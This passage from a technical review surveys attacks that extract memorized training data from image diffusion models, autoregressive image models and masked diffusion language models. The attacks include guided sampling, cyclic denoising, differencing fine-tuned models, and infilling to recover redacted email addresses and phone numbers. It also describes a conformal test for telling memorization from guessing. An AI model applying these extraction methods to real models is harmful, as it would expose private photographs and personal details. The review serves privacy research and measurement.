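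For comparison, they scored 13 million prompts written by real users and tested the 200 with the highest scores. This was slower, taking 5.7 hours per memorized picture, but it shows that some prompts from ordinary users trigger copies.

If pictures with the same layout count as one, the dataset has 151 memorized pictures for Stable Diffusion 1, compared with 111 in Webster's. It has 55 for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 25, and 51 for DeepFloyd IF, compared with 17. It also lists 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, about 20 for each picture, but the researchers produced many of them by varying prompts they already had, including Webster's.

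Many of the pictures show products, including a shirt and a rug that were on sale at the time. For some, the search engine found over 100 web pictures with the same layout in different colours.

A reverse image search can show that a picture is on the web, but not that it was in the training data. This matters little for a near-exact copy of a specific photograph, since the model must have learned it from that photograph or a near-duplicate. More seriously, the search can't confirm copies of private pictures or pictures that have since disappeared from the web. The attacker also needs the network's noise predictions, which a commercial service doesn't normally provide.

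### Labels made from the model's own outputs

Some diffusion models take no prompt or label. An attacker can sample from them and hope for a copy of a training image, but has no obvious way to steer them towards one. *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates labels for such a model from its own outputs.

The researchers first generate a large set of pictures and use a separate network to turn each one into a list of features. A clustering program sorts the pictures into 100 groups by these features, and the researchers discard any group whose members are too dissimilar. They use each remaining group as a label and train a classifier to predict the label from noisy pictures at every stage of denoising.

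During the attack, the program picks a group c at random and uses the classifier to push each denoising step towards it:

guided direction = model's direction + λ × gradient of log Pr(c | noisy picture)

The gradient gives the change in the picture that would most increase the classifier's confidence in group c, and λ sets how strongly that change is applied. For large models such as Stable Diffusion, training this classifier takes too much computation. The researchers instead add a small set of trainable weights to the model, a technique called LoRA, and train them so that the model responds to the new labels. Both methods require full access to the model but no training pictures or captions.

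The table shows the share of outputs with an SSCD similarity above 0.6 to at least one training picture. "Ordinary classifier" means guidance by a classifier that isn't adapted to noisy pictures.

| Training data | Outputs | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ-FI (faces) | 51,200 | 0.044% | 0.090% | 0.141% |
| CelebA, 25,000 faces | 50,000 | 0% | 0.010% | 0.030% |
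| CelebA, full set | 5,120 | 0% | 0% | 0.023% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 2,560 | 0% | 0% | 0.039% |
| LAION-5B (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 512,000 | 0% | 0.096% | 0.131% |

SIDE does best in every row, but the numbers are very small. The ImageNet figure represents a single picture, and for the 25,000 faces, SIDE produced about 15 close matches against 5 for the ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues highlight a much larger figure for the same faces, 20.5% against 8.7%. It covers outputs with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.5, below the usual cut-off even for a partial copy.

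On Stable Diffusion, the paper counts only copies of pictures that Hong and colleagues had already found, so its count would miss any new ones. SIDE's close matches came from roughly 30 different training pictures, compared with about 15 for the ordinary classifier. With more than 400 groups, the attack found a greater variety of pictures, but slightly fewer of its outputs were copies.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why labels help. They measure memorization by how closely the model's output distribution matches the training examples, using KL divergence. They prove that a model that has perfectly learned one labelled group matches that group at least as well as a model of the whole dataset does. But a model could meet this condition by learning what the group looks like in general, without copying any picture in it. The theorem therefore explains why guidance leads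 to the right region of the data, while evidence of copying has to come from the experiments.

### Adding and removing noise for thousands of cycles

Sharma and Martiniani's cyclic denoising needs even less preparation. It uses no prompts, labels, extra classifier or training data, and can start from any picture, even pure noise. Each cycle adds noise up to a chosen level, removes it completely, and passes the result to the next cycle. The researchers ran 10,000 cycles at a time.

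If a picture persists through these cycles, the model must be pulling the process back to it. After each cycle, the program computes the cosine similarity between the new result and the previous one. A long run of values near 1 means the process has settled, and the attacker then inspects the picture.

One run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 started from an unrelated photograph. It settled on a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 cycles, then moved to a room with a white couch. Small details, such as the pictures on the wall, kept changing. Both rooms are backgrounds that online shops reuse to display different artworks. Sharma and Martiniani note that Somepalli and colleagues had already traced both scenes to duplicated training images.

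The amount of noise determines what the process finds. They write it as γ, the share of the denoising steps that each cycle covers.

- At γ of 0.4 or less, the process usually collapses to a plain colour, a simple shape or a striped pattern.
- At moderate levels, it finds logos and stock graphics, such as the notice a photo-hosting site shows when a picture is unavailable.
- At high levels, roughly 0.7 to 0.86, it finds product photographs and room scenes.
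- Near 1, each cycle erases almost everything, and the results are little different from ordinary random samples.

These ranges are specific to Stable Diffusion. On a CIFAR-10 model, a γ of 0.39 was enough to recover an image of a car that Nasr and colleagues had also found. The process later switched to a mirror image of the same car, probably because the training data included flipped copies.

To test whether stability indicates memorization, the researchers started from prompts known to trigger copies, waited for the picture to settle, then removed the prompt and continued for 1,000 cycles. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz and one other memorized picture each survived in four of five runs, a third survived in only one, and two more survived in none. For comparison, they used the prompt "Abbey Road album cover", which produced a rough version of the street crossing rather than a copy of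 the cover. That picture disappeared fastest. A picture that persists is therefore probably memorized, but fading doesn't rule out memorization.

The experiments took less than 1,000 GPU-hours in total, much of it spent on noise levels that produced nothing useful. The paper shows about a dozen pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion, and its authors say they found many more. They did not measure what share of the memorized pictures the method can recover. They argue that ordinary sampling may badly underestimate memorization, because some pictures are stable but rarely appear in samples. This is plausible, but the Stable Diffusion examples are mostly logos, products and room scenes that appear widely on the web, so they are weak evidence that the method can recover rare or private pictures.

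### Models fine-tuned on a few pictures

Many people adapt an image model to a particular person, object or artistic style by training it further on a handful of pictures. They often share the adapted model on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where anyone can also download the original. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the difference between the two models to recover the new training pictures.

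They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from what it knew before towards the new pictures. If p is the original model's distribution, q is the distribution of the new pictures, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the fine-tuned distribution is roughly

p_fine(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 − λ) × q(x)^λ

A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of predictions:

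fine-tuned prediction = (1 − λ) × original prediction + λ × target prediction

The attacker can compute the first two predictions and solve for the third. With w = 1/λ, this gives

target prediction = fine-tuned prediction + (w − 1) × (fine-tuned prediction − original prediction)

The attack therefore continues in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model. If λ is one third, w is 3, and the program adds twice the difference between the two models' predictions. Classifier-free guidance uses the same formula, but with predictions made with and without a caption in place of those from the two models.

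If the attacker knows the training caption, the method combines both ideas by comparing the fine-tuned model given the caption with the original model given no caption. The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the caption. Wu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because model owners sometimes publish captions, and an attacker can partly recover them from the changed weights. The combined formula includes a small correction that should be positive in theory but worked best when slightly negative, so the derivation is only a rough guide.

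The attacker generates 50 pictures for every training picture and groups similar ones together, tightening the similarity limit until there are as many groups as training pictures. The most typical picture in each group is the attacker's guess. To do this, the attacker must know or guess how many training pictures there were.

The table compares this method, called FineXtract, with ordinary caption guidance followed by the same grouping. It shows the average share of training pictures each method recovered at two SSCD cut-offs. DreamBooth retrains most of the model's weights, while LoRA trains only a small set of added weights.

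| Fine-tuned models | Caption guidance, above 0.7 | FineXtract, above 0.7 | Caption guidance, above 0.6 | FineXtract, above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, DreamBooth | 15% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| Objects, LoRA | 1% | 4% | 5% | 18% |
| Artists' styles, DreamBooth | 3% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| Artists' styles, LoRA | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Public models, DreamBooth | 4% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Public models, LoRA | 0% | 2% | 4% | 11% |

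The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 20% in most cases, which fits the looser cut-off better than the stricter one. These rates are still far higher than the rate for the original Stable Diffusion, where the 2023 attack found copies for about 0.03% of captions. Each object model had trained on only four to six pictures, and each style model on ten. The attack became less successful as the number of training pictures grew.

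LoRA models leaked much less than DreamBooth models in every comparison. The last two rows matter most in practice because they come from models that people had published, but there were only ten. The researchers chose models whose training pictures were also public so they could check the results.

Fine-tuned models pose a particular privacy risk because the pictures used for fine-tuning may be someone's own photographs. The same attack could help an artist show that someone had trained a model on their work without permission. In a small test, heavily altering the pictures before training cut the attack's success rate by the looser measure from 35% to 8% or less, but it made the pictures the model generated largely unusable.

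### Newer image models and video

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2022 and 2023. The fine-tuning attack also worked on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2, where it recovered 25% of the fine-tuning pictures at the looser cut-off. That test covered only four artists and did not cover SDXL's original training data.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026), a paper about preventing copying, includes a small test of Stable Diffusion 3. The test used 500 prompts that Webster had identified as triggering memorized pictures in older models. Only 39 gave a picture with an SSCD similarity above 0.3 to the training image, and those 39 averaged 0.34, well below the usual cut-off of 0.5 for a partial copy. Across all 500 prompts, the average was 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.33 for Stable Diffusion 2.

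As Zhao and colleagues point out, these results are weak evidence that Stable Diffusion 3 is safe, because the prompts were chosen for earlier models. A new model may have memorized different pictures, or may need different prompts to produce the same ones. For DeepFloyd IF, prompts borrowed from Stable Diffusion 1 turned up 17 memorized pictures, while Hong and colleagues' dataset has 51. A fairer test would search for prompts on the new model itself.

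Commercial services are harder to attack with these methods because they usually return only the finished picture. Sharma and Martiniani say that cyclic denoising does not apply directly to such services. Webster's edge test needs control over the number of steps, which Midjourney v4 offered. Otherwise, the attacker can only guess captions and check whether the same picture keeps appearing.

None of the experiments described here used a video generator. Chen and colleagues cite one study of copying in video diffusion models, *Frame by Familiar Frame* by Rahman, Perera and Patel (2024). These models also generate by removing noise, so the same kinds of attack could in principle apply to them. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a copy, because a video can reproduce a single training frame in a new scene, or copy a movement while changing how everything looks.

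## Image models that predict tokens and text models that denoise

GPT-2 generates text one token at a time and Stable Diffusion generates images by removing noise, so comparing them mixes the effect of the medium with the effect of the generation method. Two less common kinds of model help separate these effects. Some image models predict tokens, as GPT-2 does, and some language models use a form of diffusion that starts from fully masked text and fills it in over several steps.

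| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-2, Llama, Pythia | LLaDA, Dream |
| Images | VAR, RAR | Stable Diffusion, Imagen |

If image and text models behave alike whenever they generate in the same way, the generation process is the likely cause. If image models behave alike however they generate, the medium is the more likely cause. The models also differ in size, training data and training time, so few comparisons isolate either cause.

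### Turning a picture into tokens

Early autoregressive image models predicted one pixel at a time, row by row, which took too much computation for large pictures. Newer models first compress the picture into a small grid of vectors and replace each vector with an entry from a fixed list, called a codebook. The entry's number in the list is the token. Once the model has predicted all the tokens, a decoder turns them into pixels. The probability of a picture's tokens is a product of conditional probabilities, as it is for a passage of text.

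Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked three families of image model in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and take a class label as their prompt.

- VAR predicts a series of ten grids, from very coarse to fine. All the tokens in a grid come out at once.
- RAR predicts 256 tokens one by one. Its training shuffles their order, so that the model learns to use context from every side.
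- MAR uses continuous values instead of codebook entries and produces them in batches with a small diffusion model. It therefore belongs partly in each column of the table.

### Completing a picture from its first tokens

The attack adapts the prefix test for text. Completing all 1.28 million training pictures would take a lot of computation, so Kowalczuk and colleagues screened them first:

1. Convert a training picture into tokens and feed in the whole sequence. In a single pass, the model predicts each token from the true tokens that precede it.
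2. Compute the percentage of wrong predictions, and keep the five pictures with the lowest error in each class. This leaves 5,000 candidates.
3. Give the model the class label and the first few tokens of each candidate, and let it complete the rest with greedy decoding.
4. Decode the result into pixels, and count it as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original is at least 0.75.

MAR predicts continuous values, so the screening measured how far each prediction was from the true value rather than marking it right or wrong. It revealed 5% of the tokens to the model and calculated the squared distance between the predicted and true values of the rest.

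The attack extracted 698 pictures from VAR-d30, the largest VAR model tested, with 2.1 billion parameters. It extracted 36 from RAR-XXL (1.5 billion) and 5 from MAR-H (0.9 billion), and none from smaller versions. The 698 pictures are 14% of the candidates and about 0.05% of the training set. The true total for VAR-d30 could be higher, because the screening kept only five pictures per class.

All of these copies are matches in pixels. No completion reproduced the original's tokens exactly, so the usual test for text would have found no copies. The tokens probably differ because different codebook entries can decode to patches that look nearly the same.

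The prefix was 30 tokens for VAR and RAR, and 5 for MAR. For RAR, 30 tokens is about an eighth of the picture's tokens. VAR's first tokens describe the whole frame at very low resolution, so its prefix is more like a tiny thumbnail than a strip of the picture. With longer prefixes, the models also began to reproduce pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which they had never trained on, so the researchers chose lengths at which this did not happen. VAR-d30 reproduced at least one training image, a photograph of a wine bottle, from the class label alone.

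Many of the extracted pictures have an unusual background or an awkward crop. The researchers suggest that a prefix containing part of an odd background can identify a single training picture. They extracted five of the same pictures from both VAR-d30 and RAR-XXL. If each model had memorized pictures at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.02 pictures.

The smaller counts are not very stable. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, reran the attack with the same code and extracted 672 pictures from VAR-d30 and 75 from RAR-XXL. The VAR count is close to the original, but the RAR count doubled. The researchers explain that the original experiment ran across several machines and left out some samples.

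### 5,000 generations against 175 million

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that autoregressive image models leak far more training data than diffusion models. They compare their 5,000 generations with the 175 million that the 2023 attack on Stable Diffusion needed to find 50 training images.

This comparison is misleading because the two attackers started with very different information. The attacker of VAR had the training images, ran the model on every one to find the best candidates, and then supplied part of each candidate as a prompt. The attacker in the 2023 study had only captions and used most of the 175 million generations to find which captions produced copies.

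The number of generations also depends heavily on which captions the attacker tries. The same study tried far fewer captions on Imagen and found over 80 times as many images per generation. The figure of 50 leaves out nearly half of the 94 images the attack found in Stable Diffusion.

An attacker can use inpainting to give a diffusion model part of a picture, although Kowalczuk and colleagues write that extraction from diffusion models can rely only on a label or a prompt. A fairer experiment would give a diffusion model trained on ImageNet a similar amount of each training picture and count the completions that meet the same SSCD threshold.

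The 2023 attack is also an old basis for comparison. *MGE* (2026) presents a newer attack on image diffusion models that uses membership signals to guide extraction, instead of generating images first and filtering them afterwards.

### Membership tests on models of similar size

Membership inference offers a better comparison because Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran it on eight diffusion models trained on ImageNet. They used 10,000 training images and 10,000 validation images to measure what percentage of the training images each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. Random guessing would identify 1% of the training images.

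Methods designed for language models did poorly, identifying at most 16.7% of the training pictures for VAR-d30. When the researchers compared each token's probability with and without the class label, the attack identified 94.6% for VAR-d30 and 49.8% for RAR-XXL. The best result on any of the diffusion models was 6.4%. These figures include a correction from February 2026. A default setting had dropped the class label from about 10% of the pictures in the VAR tests, which made the attack look weaker than it was.

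Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ICAS*, independently arrived at nearly the same signal. For a picture with tokens x₁ to xₙ and class label c, its basic form is

score = Σ ( log Pr(xᵢ | c, earlier tokens) − log Pr(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

The full method gives more weight to tokens with low scores. On VAR-d30 it reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.775 for the model's plain loss. The subtraction probably corrects for pictures that are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, as the smaller model did for text in the attack on GPT-2. Wen and colleagues' test for memorized captions on Stable Diffusion uses a similar comparison, so this signal works with both token prediction and denoising.

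But VAR-d30 is two to five times as large as the diffusion models in the study, and larger autoregressive models leaked much more. The table therefore compares models of more similar size, using the strongest attack on each. The fourth column counts every picture the model processed in training, including repeats.

| Model | Generation | Parameters | Pictures processed | Training pictures identified |
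|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d20 | Tokens, coarse to fine | 0.60 billion | 0.32 billion | 9.3% |
| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.68 billion | 1.79 billion | 6.4% |
| VAR-d24 | Tokens, coarse to fine | 1.0 billion | 0.38 billion | 25.4% |
| RAR-XL | Tokens, one by one | 0.96 billion | 0.51 billion | 26.1% |
| MAR-H | Autoregressive with a diffusion module | 0.94 billion | 0.51 billion | 3.4% |
| DiMR-G/2R | Diffusion | 1.06 billion | 1.02 billion | 1.2% |

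At about a billion parameters, autoregressive models still leak far more than diffusion models, so size can't fully explain the gap. The gap nearly disappears at about 0.6 billion parameters, but SiT-XL/2 leaks the most of the diffusion models and had processed more than five times as many images as VAR-d20. The claim that autoregressive models leak orders of magnitude more therefore depends mostly on the largest autoregressive models.

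The attacks also differ between the two kinds of model, and a better attack on diffusion models could narrow the gap. To check this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same simple attack, which uses only the training loss, on every model. It identified 1.4% to 5.7% of the training pictures for the autoregressive models and about 1% for the diffusion models. The test was not fully equal, because an autoregressive model such as VAR gives an exact loss, whereas the diffusion models' loss was measured at one random timestep with one random draw of noise. A version with a fixed timestep and several draws still identified no more than 1.6%.

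MAR is perhaps the most informative case because it generates a picture piece by piece, as the other autoregressive models do, but leaks about as little training data as many of the diffusion models. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute this to its diffusion module, which gives the attacker no token probabilities. This explanation fits the results, although MAR also differs from VAR and RAR in its architecture and training.

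They also argue, with less support, that autoregressive training exposes a model to more information because each picture provides many sequences to predict. As evidence, they say that RAR, with 256 prediction steps, leaks more than VAR, which has 10. In the corrected figures, however, VAR-d20 leaks slightly more than RAR-L, the closest RAR model in size. Yu and colleagues also found that models working from coarse to fine were the easiest to test for membership.

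An image model that predicts tokens doesn't necessarily leak information about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) tested PixelCNN++, an older model that predicts pixels in sequence, on CIFAR-10. Only one attack beat random guessing at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers had trained the models for fewer epochs than usual to save computation, which probably explains the weak signal.

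All these image models are also fairly small, and their training sets are tiny compared with those of commercial models. Kowalczuk and colleagues could not test larger text-to-image models such as Infinity, because the developers have not fully disclosed their training data. They tested VAR-CLIP, a version of VAR-d16 that takes captions instead of class labels. The attack identified 6.1% of its training pictures, twice the share for the ordinary VAR-d16, so captions may increase leakage.

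### Language models that fill in masks

A diffusion language model usually replaces tokens with masks instead of adding numerical noise. In training, the program picks a fraction t between 0 and 1, hides about that share of the tokens, and has the model predict them from the visible ones on both sides. The loss for one example is

L = −(1/t) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum covers the hidden positions. To generate text, the model starts with every position masked and fills in some of them at each step. In the simplest version, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the main models in this research, normally fill in the positions they are most confident about first.

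Because the model can fill any gap, testing only whether it can continue a prefix may miss much of what it has memorized. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* generalizes probabilistic extraction to any pattern of masks. Let M be the set of hidden positions in a training sequence. The sequence is (n, p)-discoverably extractable under M if, given the visible tokens, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts recovers every hidden token exactly is at least p. If M is the last 50 tokens, this is the ordinary prefix test.

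The attempts formula needs the probability of success in one attempt. For an autoregressive model, one pass gives it. For a masked model, it also depends on the order in which the model fills the gaps and on how many it fills at once:

p_z = Π Pr(correct token at position i | tokens visible before the step that fills i)

The product runs over all hidden positions. A random sampler may use a different order each time, so the researchers averaged p_z over many random orders. They checked the method on 200 examples with their own 1.1-billion-parameter model. Estimates from 1,024 mask patterns agreed closely with the success rates in 100,000 generations per example.

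### Why more denoising steps produce more exact copies

When a model fills in several tokens in the same step, it can't use any of them as context for the others. Suppose a model has to restore a first name and a surname, and from the visible text it gives each correct token a probability of 50%. If it fills in both in one step, it gets both right 25% of the time. If it fills in the first name first, and having the correct first name raises the probability of the correct surname to 90%, it gets both right 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time.

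"Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models" states this idea as a theorem, assuming that additional correct context never makes the right tokens less likely. It compares two schedules that recover tokens in the same order, one of which splits the steps of the other into smaller ones. Under the finer schedule, each token has at least as much correct context when the model predicts it, so no probability in the product can be lower. The finer schedule is therefore at least as likely to recover the whole sequence, and filling one token per step gives the highest probability.

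The assumption is plausible, but a real model may not always satisfy it. Real samplers may also change the order in which they fill tokens when the number of steps changes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an increase for them. Experiments do show the expected trend. After training on the Enron emails, LLaDA-8B had at least an even chance of revealing each of 9 email addresses, out of 3,000 tested, within 10,000 attempts when it filled all the gaps in one step. With one token per step, the number rose to 179. In one example, the one-step version produced the domain "nsio.com" instead of "iso.com", while the step-by-step version recovered the address exactly.

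The paper also describes autoregressive generation as the limiting case of diffusion, with one token per step in a fixed order. This is true of sampling, but the two kinds of model are trained differently and so have different weights. The theorem therefore can't show which will memorize more.

In a separate experiment on that question, the researchers trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same tokenizer and amount of computation. They then trained each model for one pass through the Enron emails and prompted it with the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. By the same criterion, 213 of 3,000 email addresses were extractable from the autoregressive model and 16 from the diffusion model, even when the diffusion model generated one token per step. For phone numbers, the counts were 5 and 0.

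This is the best-controlled comparison of the two generation processes. LLaDA-8B leaked fewer addresses than the small autoregressive model, even though it is about seven times as large and had been trained on about 150 times as much text before the Enron training. However, the test requires continuing text from left to right, which is what autoregressive models are trained to do. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) notes that random masking trains a model on a vast number of token orders, of which left to right is only one. A prefix test may therefore underestimate how much the diffusion model has memorized.

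### Hiding the middle instead of the end

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested this possibility. In infilling extraction, the attacker chooses which tokens to reveal and the model restores the others. The attack succeeds if

g(x ⊗ m) = x

where x is the training text, m marks the hidden positions, ⊗ replaces those tokens with masks, and g is the model's decoding procedure.

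Nobody outside the companies knows what LLaDA and Dream were originally trained on, so the researchers fine-tuned both models for five epochs on 10,000 sequences from the Pile, a public text collection. They then revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage, varying the positions of the revealed tokens. The table shows the share of passages that each model restored exactly, averaged over five fine-tuned copies.

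| Visible tokens | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 50 at random positions | 0.37% | 0.11% |

Revealing both edges more than doubled LLaDA's exact recovery compared with revealing the same amount of text as a prefix. The rates were still very low, and Dream's varied a lot between copies. Revealing both edges and revealing random positions also worked best when the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA.

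When tokens were hidden at random positions, LLaDA restored 56% of them but only 0.37% of whole passages. Nearby visible words make many hidden tokens easy to guess, so the share of correct tokens is a poor measure of memorization.

Infilling can also recover a prompt from its response. After fine-tuning on prompt-response pairs, LLaDA restored 3.4% of the prompts exactly when given the responses, and Dream restored 1.8%. Both models restored about 10% of the responses when given the prompts. Wang and Asokan describe recovering prompts as impossible for autoregressive models. That seems too strong, because an attacker could generate possible prompts and check how probable each one makes the known response.

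### Recovering redacted email addresses

Infilling makes a bigger difference when an attacker already has most of the text. Wang and Asokan imagine a company that trains a model on private messages and later releases them with email addresses blacked out, perhaps under a court order. The attacker puts masks where the addresses were and asks the model to fill them in.

To test this, they fine-tuned LLaDA, Dream and the autoregressive LLaMA-2 on 10,000 Enron messages. The table shows the share of email addresses that each model restored exactly. In the second row, the attacker samples 16 continuations of the text before the address, appends the known text that follows the address to each one, and keeps the version with the lowest perplexity.

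| Attack | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy completion from the text before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| 16 samples, ranked using the text after the address | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Infilling with only the address hidden | Not applicable | 40.5% | 10.8% |

LLaMA-2, an autoregressive model, recovers more than twice as many addresses as LLaDA when both are given only the prefix. With infilling, LLaDA recovers slightly more than LLaMA-2 does with greedy decoding, but infilling also gives LLaDA the text after the address. When the attack on LLaMA-2 uses that text too, LLaMA-2 recovers 49.9% of addresses, compared with 40.5% for LLaDA. This attack requires 16 samples and a ranking step, while LLaDA uses the later text directly.

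Infilling also gives the model one mask for each token in the address, which reveals the address's length. A document that replaces every address with the same label would not reveal it.

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA restored only 1.4% of the addresses. Wang and Asokan take this to confirm that the fine-tuned model had memorized the rest. But many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, which a model could learn in fine-tuning and apply to names in the surrounding text. Testing the fine-tuned model on Enron messages it hadn't seen would be a better control. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning is more convincing for phone numbers, which are much harder to guess. Infilling restored 28.9% of them from LLaDA after fine-tuning and 0.3% before, and for Dream the figures were 35.8% and 0.1%.

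All of this memorization came from fine-tuning on a small dataset for several epochs, so the rates don't show how much these models leak of their original training data. Earlier studies that Wang and Asokan cite tried to extract personal details from fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older model that also fills in masks, but did not reliably succeed. Developers have since built diffusion language models with up to 100 billion parameters, which these experiments did not cover.

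The decoding settings greatly affected how much training data LLaDA revealed. Recovery of addresses rose with the number of denoising steps, in line with the theorem, so decoding one token per step helps extraction. Recovery also rose when LLaDA could fill gaps in any order across a longer stretch of text, and fell when it had to work through short blocks from left to right, which is closer to how an autoregressive model generates text. Filling in the most confident predictions first worked much better than a random order.

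### Separating the medium from the generation process

Extraction tests need approximate matching when the output is an image, however the model generates it. The image models VAR and RAR predict tokens as GPT-2 does, but researchers had to compare their outputs as images to find any copies. Exact matching still works on text from LLaDA, which generates it by removing masks step by step.

In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, Elgorni and Lucibello (2026) trained masked diffusion models on small subsets of CIFAR-10, treating each of a picture's 3,072 colour values as a token. Models trained on the smallest subsets could rebuild a training picture with 95% of its tokens hidden. When the models generated pictures from scratch, the share of near-copies grew as the training set shrank. They still counted these copies by the distance between pictures, along with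 a looser test that accepted a partial match in tokens.

Whether an attacker can calculate the probability of an example depends on the kind of output the model predicts. VAR and RAR assign probabilities to image tokens, so the attacker can use the same calculation as for text. LLaDA is a diffusion model that also gives token probabilities, but the attacker has to average over different token orders, which takes more compute than using a fixed order like GPT-2's. Stable Diffusion and MAR predict continuous values by removing noise, and they give only a noisy loss. GPT-2 therefore gives an exact probability and Stable Diffusion doesn't mainly because GPT-2 predicts discrete tokens rather than continuous values.

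Which parts of a training example an attacker can use as a prompt depends on how the model generates. Diffusion models can fill a gap anywhere in a text or picture. Autoregressive models normally continue from the beginning, so an attacker who knows a later part has to use it indirectly, by ranking candidates.

Autoregressive models leaked more than diffusion models in the matched experiment on text and in most of the membership tests on images, so the generation process probably matters in both media. But it is still hard to say which process leaks more, because the text experiment used only prefixes, which favour autoregressive models, and the image comparison measured membership rather than extraction. Training time also complicates the comparison. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studied diffusion models of both images and text and found that they generalize first and memorize later.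 In its image experiments, models trained on different pictures at first generated nearly identical images, and each began to copy its own training set only with further training. A diffusion model that seems to leak little may therefore have stopped training before it began to memorize.

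## Telling memorization from a good guess

The counts so far use a close match with a training example as a sign of memorization. But a capable model can produce some examples without having seen them, because they are easy to guess. To tell memorization from guessing, researchers need to know how often the same method succeeds on examples outside the training data.

Cooper and colleagues demonstrate the "Repeat after me" loophole by asking OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of the newer ones. Someone who had tested only the training passages could have mistaken the repetition for extraction.

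More serious methods can have the same problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) count a quotation as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that produces it. With a slightly relaxed version of this test, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. Llama may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but a test that the Brunson remark also passes can't show that it did.

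### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison, which runs the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have seen. They turn this into a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new case among known ones:

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the choice of prompts and the score. The score could be the probability of a passage's true 50-token suffix given its prefix.
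2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α.
3. Collect N controls, which are passages from outside the training data that resemble the candidates in source, format and length.
4. Score the controls and the candidate in the same way.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).
6. If p is at most α, conclude that the model memorized the candidate. Otherwise, conclude nothing.

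Suppose there are 99 controls, α is 2%, and the three highest control scores are 3%, 0.4% and 0.1%. A candidate with a score of 1% has one control above it, so p = (1 + 1)/100 = 2%, and it passes. A candidate with a score of 0.2% has two controls above it, so p = 3%, and it fails. To pass, a candidate must score higher than the second-highest control, which is 0.4% here.

The test works because an unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 2% chance of coming first or second. This holds however the scores are distributed, and ties can only make the test stricter. The number of controls, N, limits the test because p can't be lower than 1/(N + 1). With 99 controls, the lowest false-positive rate the test can guarantee is 1%.

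The guarantee holds on average over the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the actual false positive rate would fall between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tested a million unseen passages at 0.1% should still expect about 1,000 false positives.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

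Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The table gives the results for greedy decoding with 50-token prefixes. The false-positive floor is the lowest false-positive rate that they could establish with these controls.

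| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model's success rate on control passages is about 24% of its rate on training passages, so a study of training passages alone would have overstated memorization. The comparison doesn't show which individual matches were guesses. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control passage, which turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff, so the true rate of successful guessing is probably lower than the measured rate.

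Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no for each passage. Probabilities let the researchers set a separate threshold for each suffix length. Keeping false positives to 0.1% required a probability above 95% for a 10-token suffix, but only about 0.0009% for a 50-token suffix. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the training passages counted as memorized at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50. Longer suffixes therefore provided more evidence of memorization, even though the model reproduced them less often. The original book study used a threshold of 0.1%, about 100 times higher than the 50-token threshold here, so it was stricter than necessary for this text.

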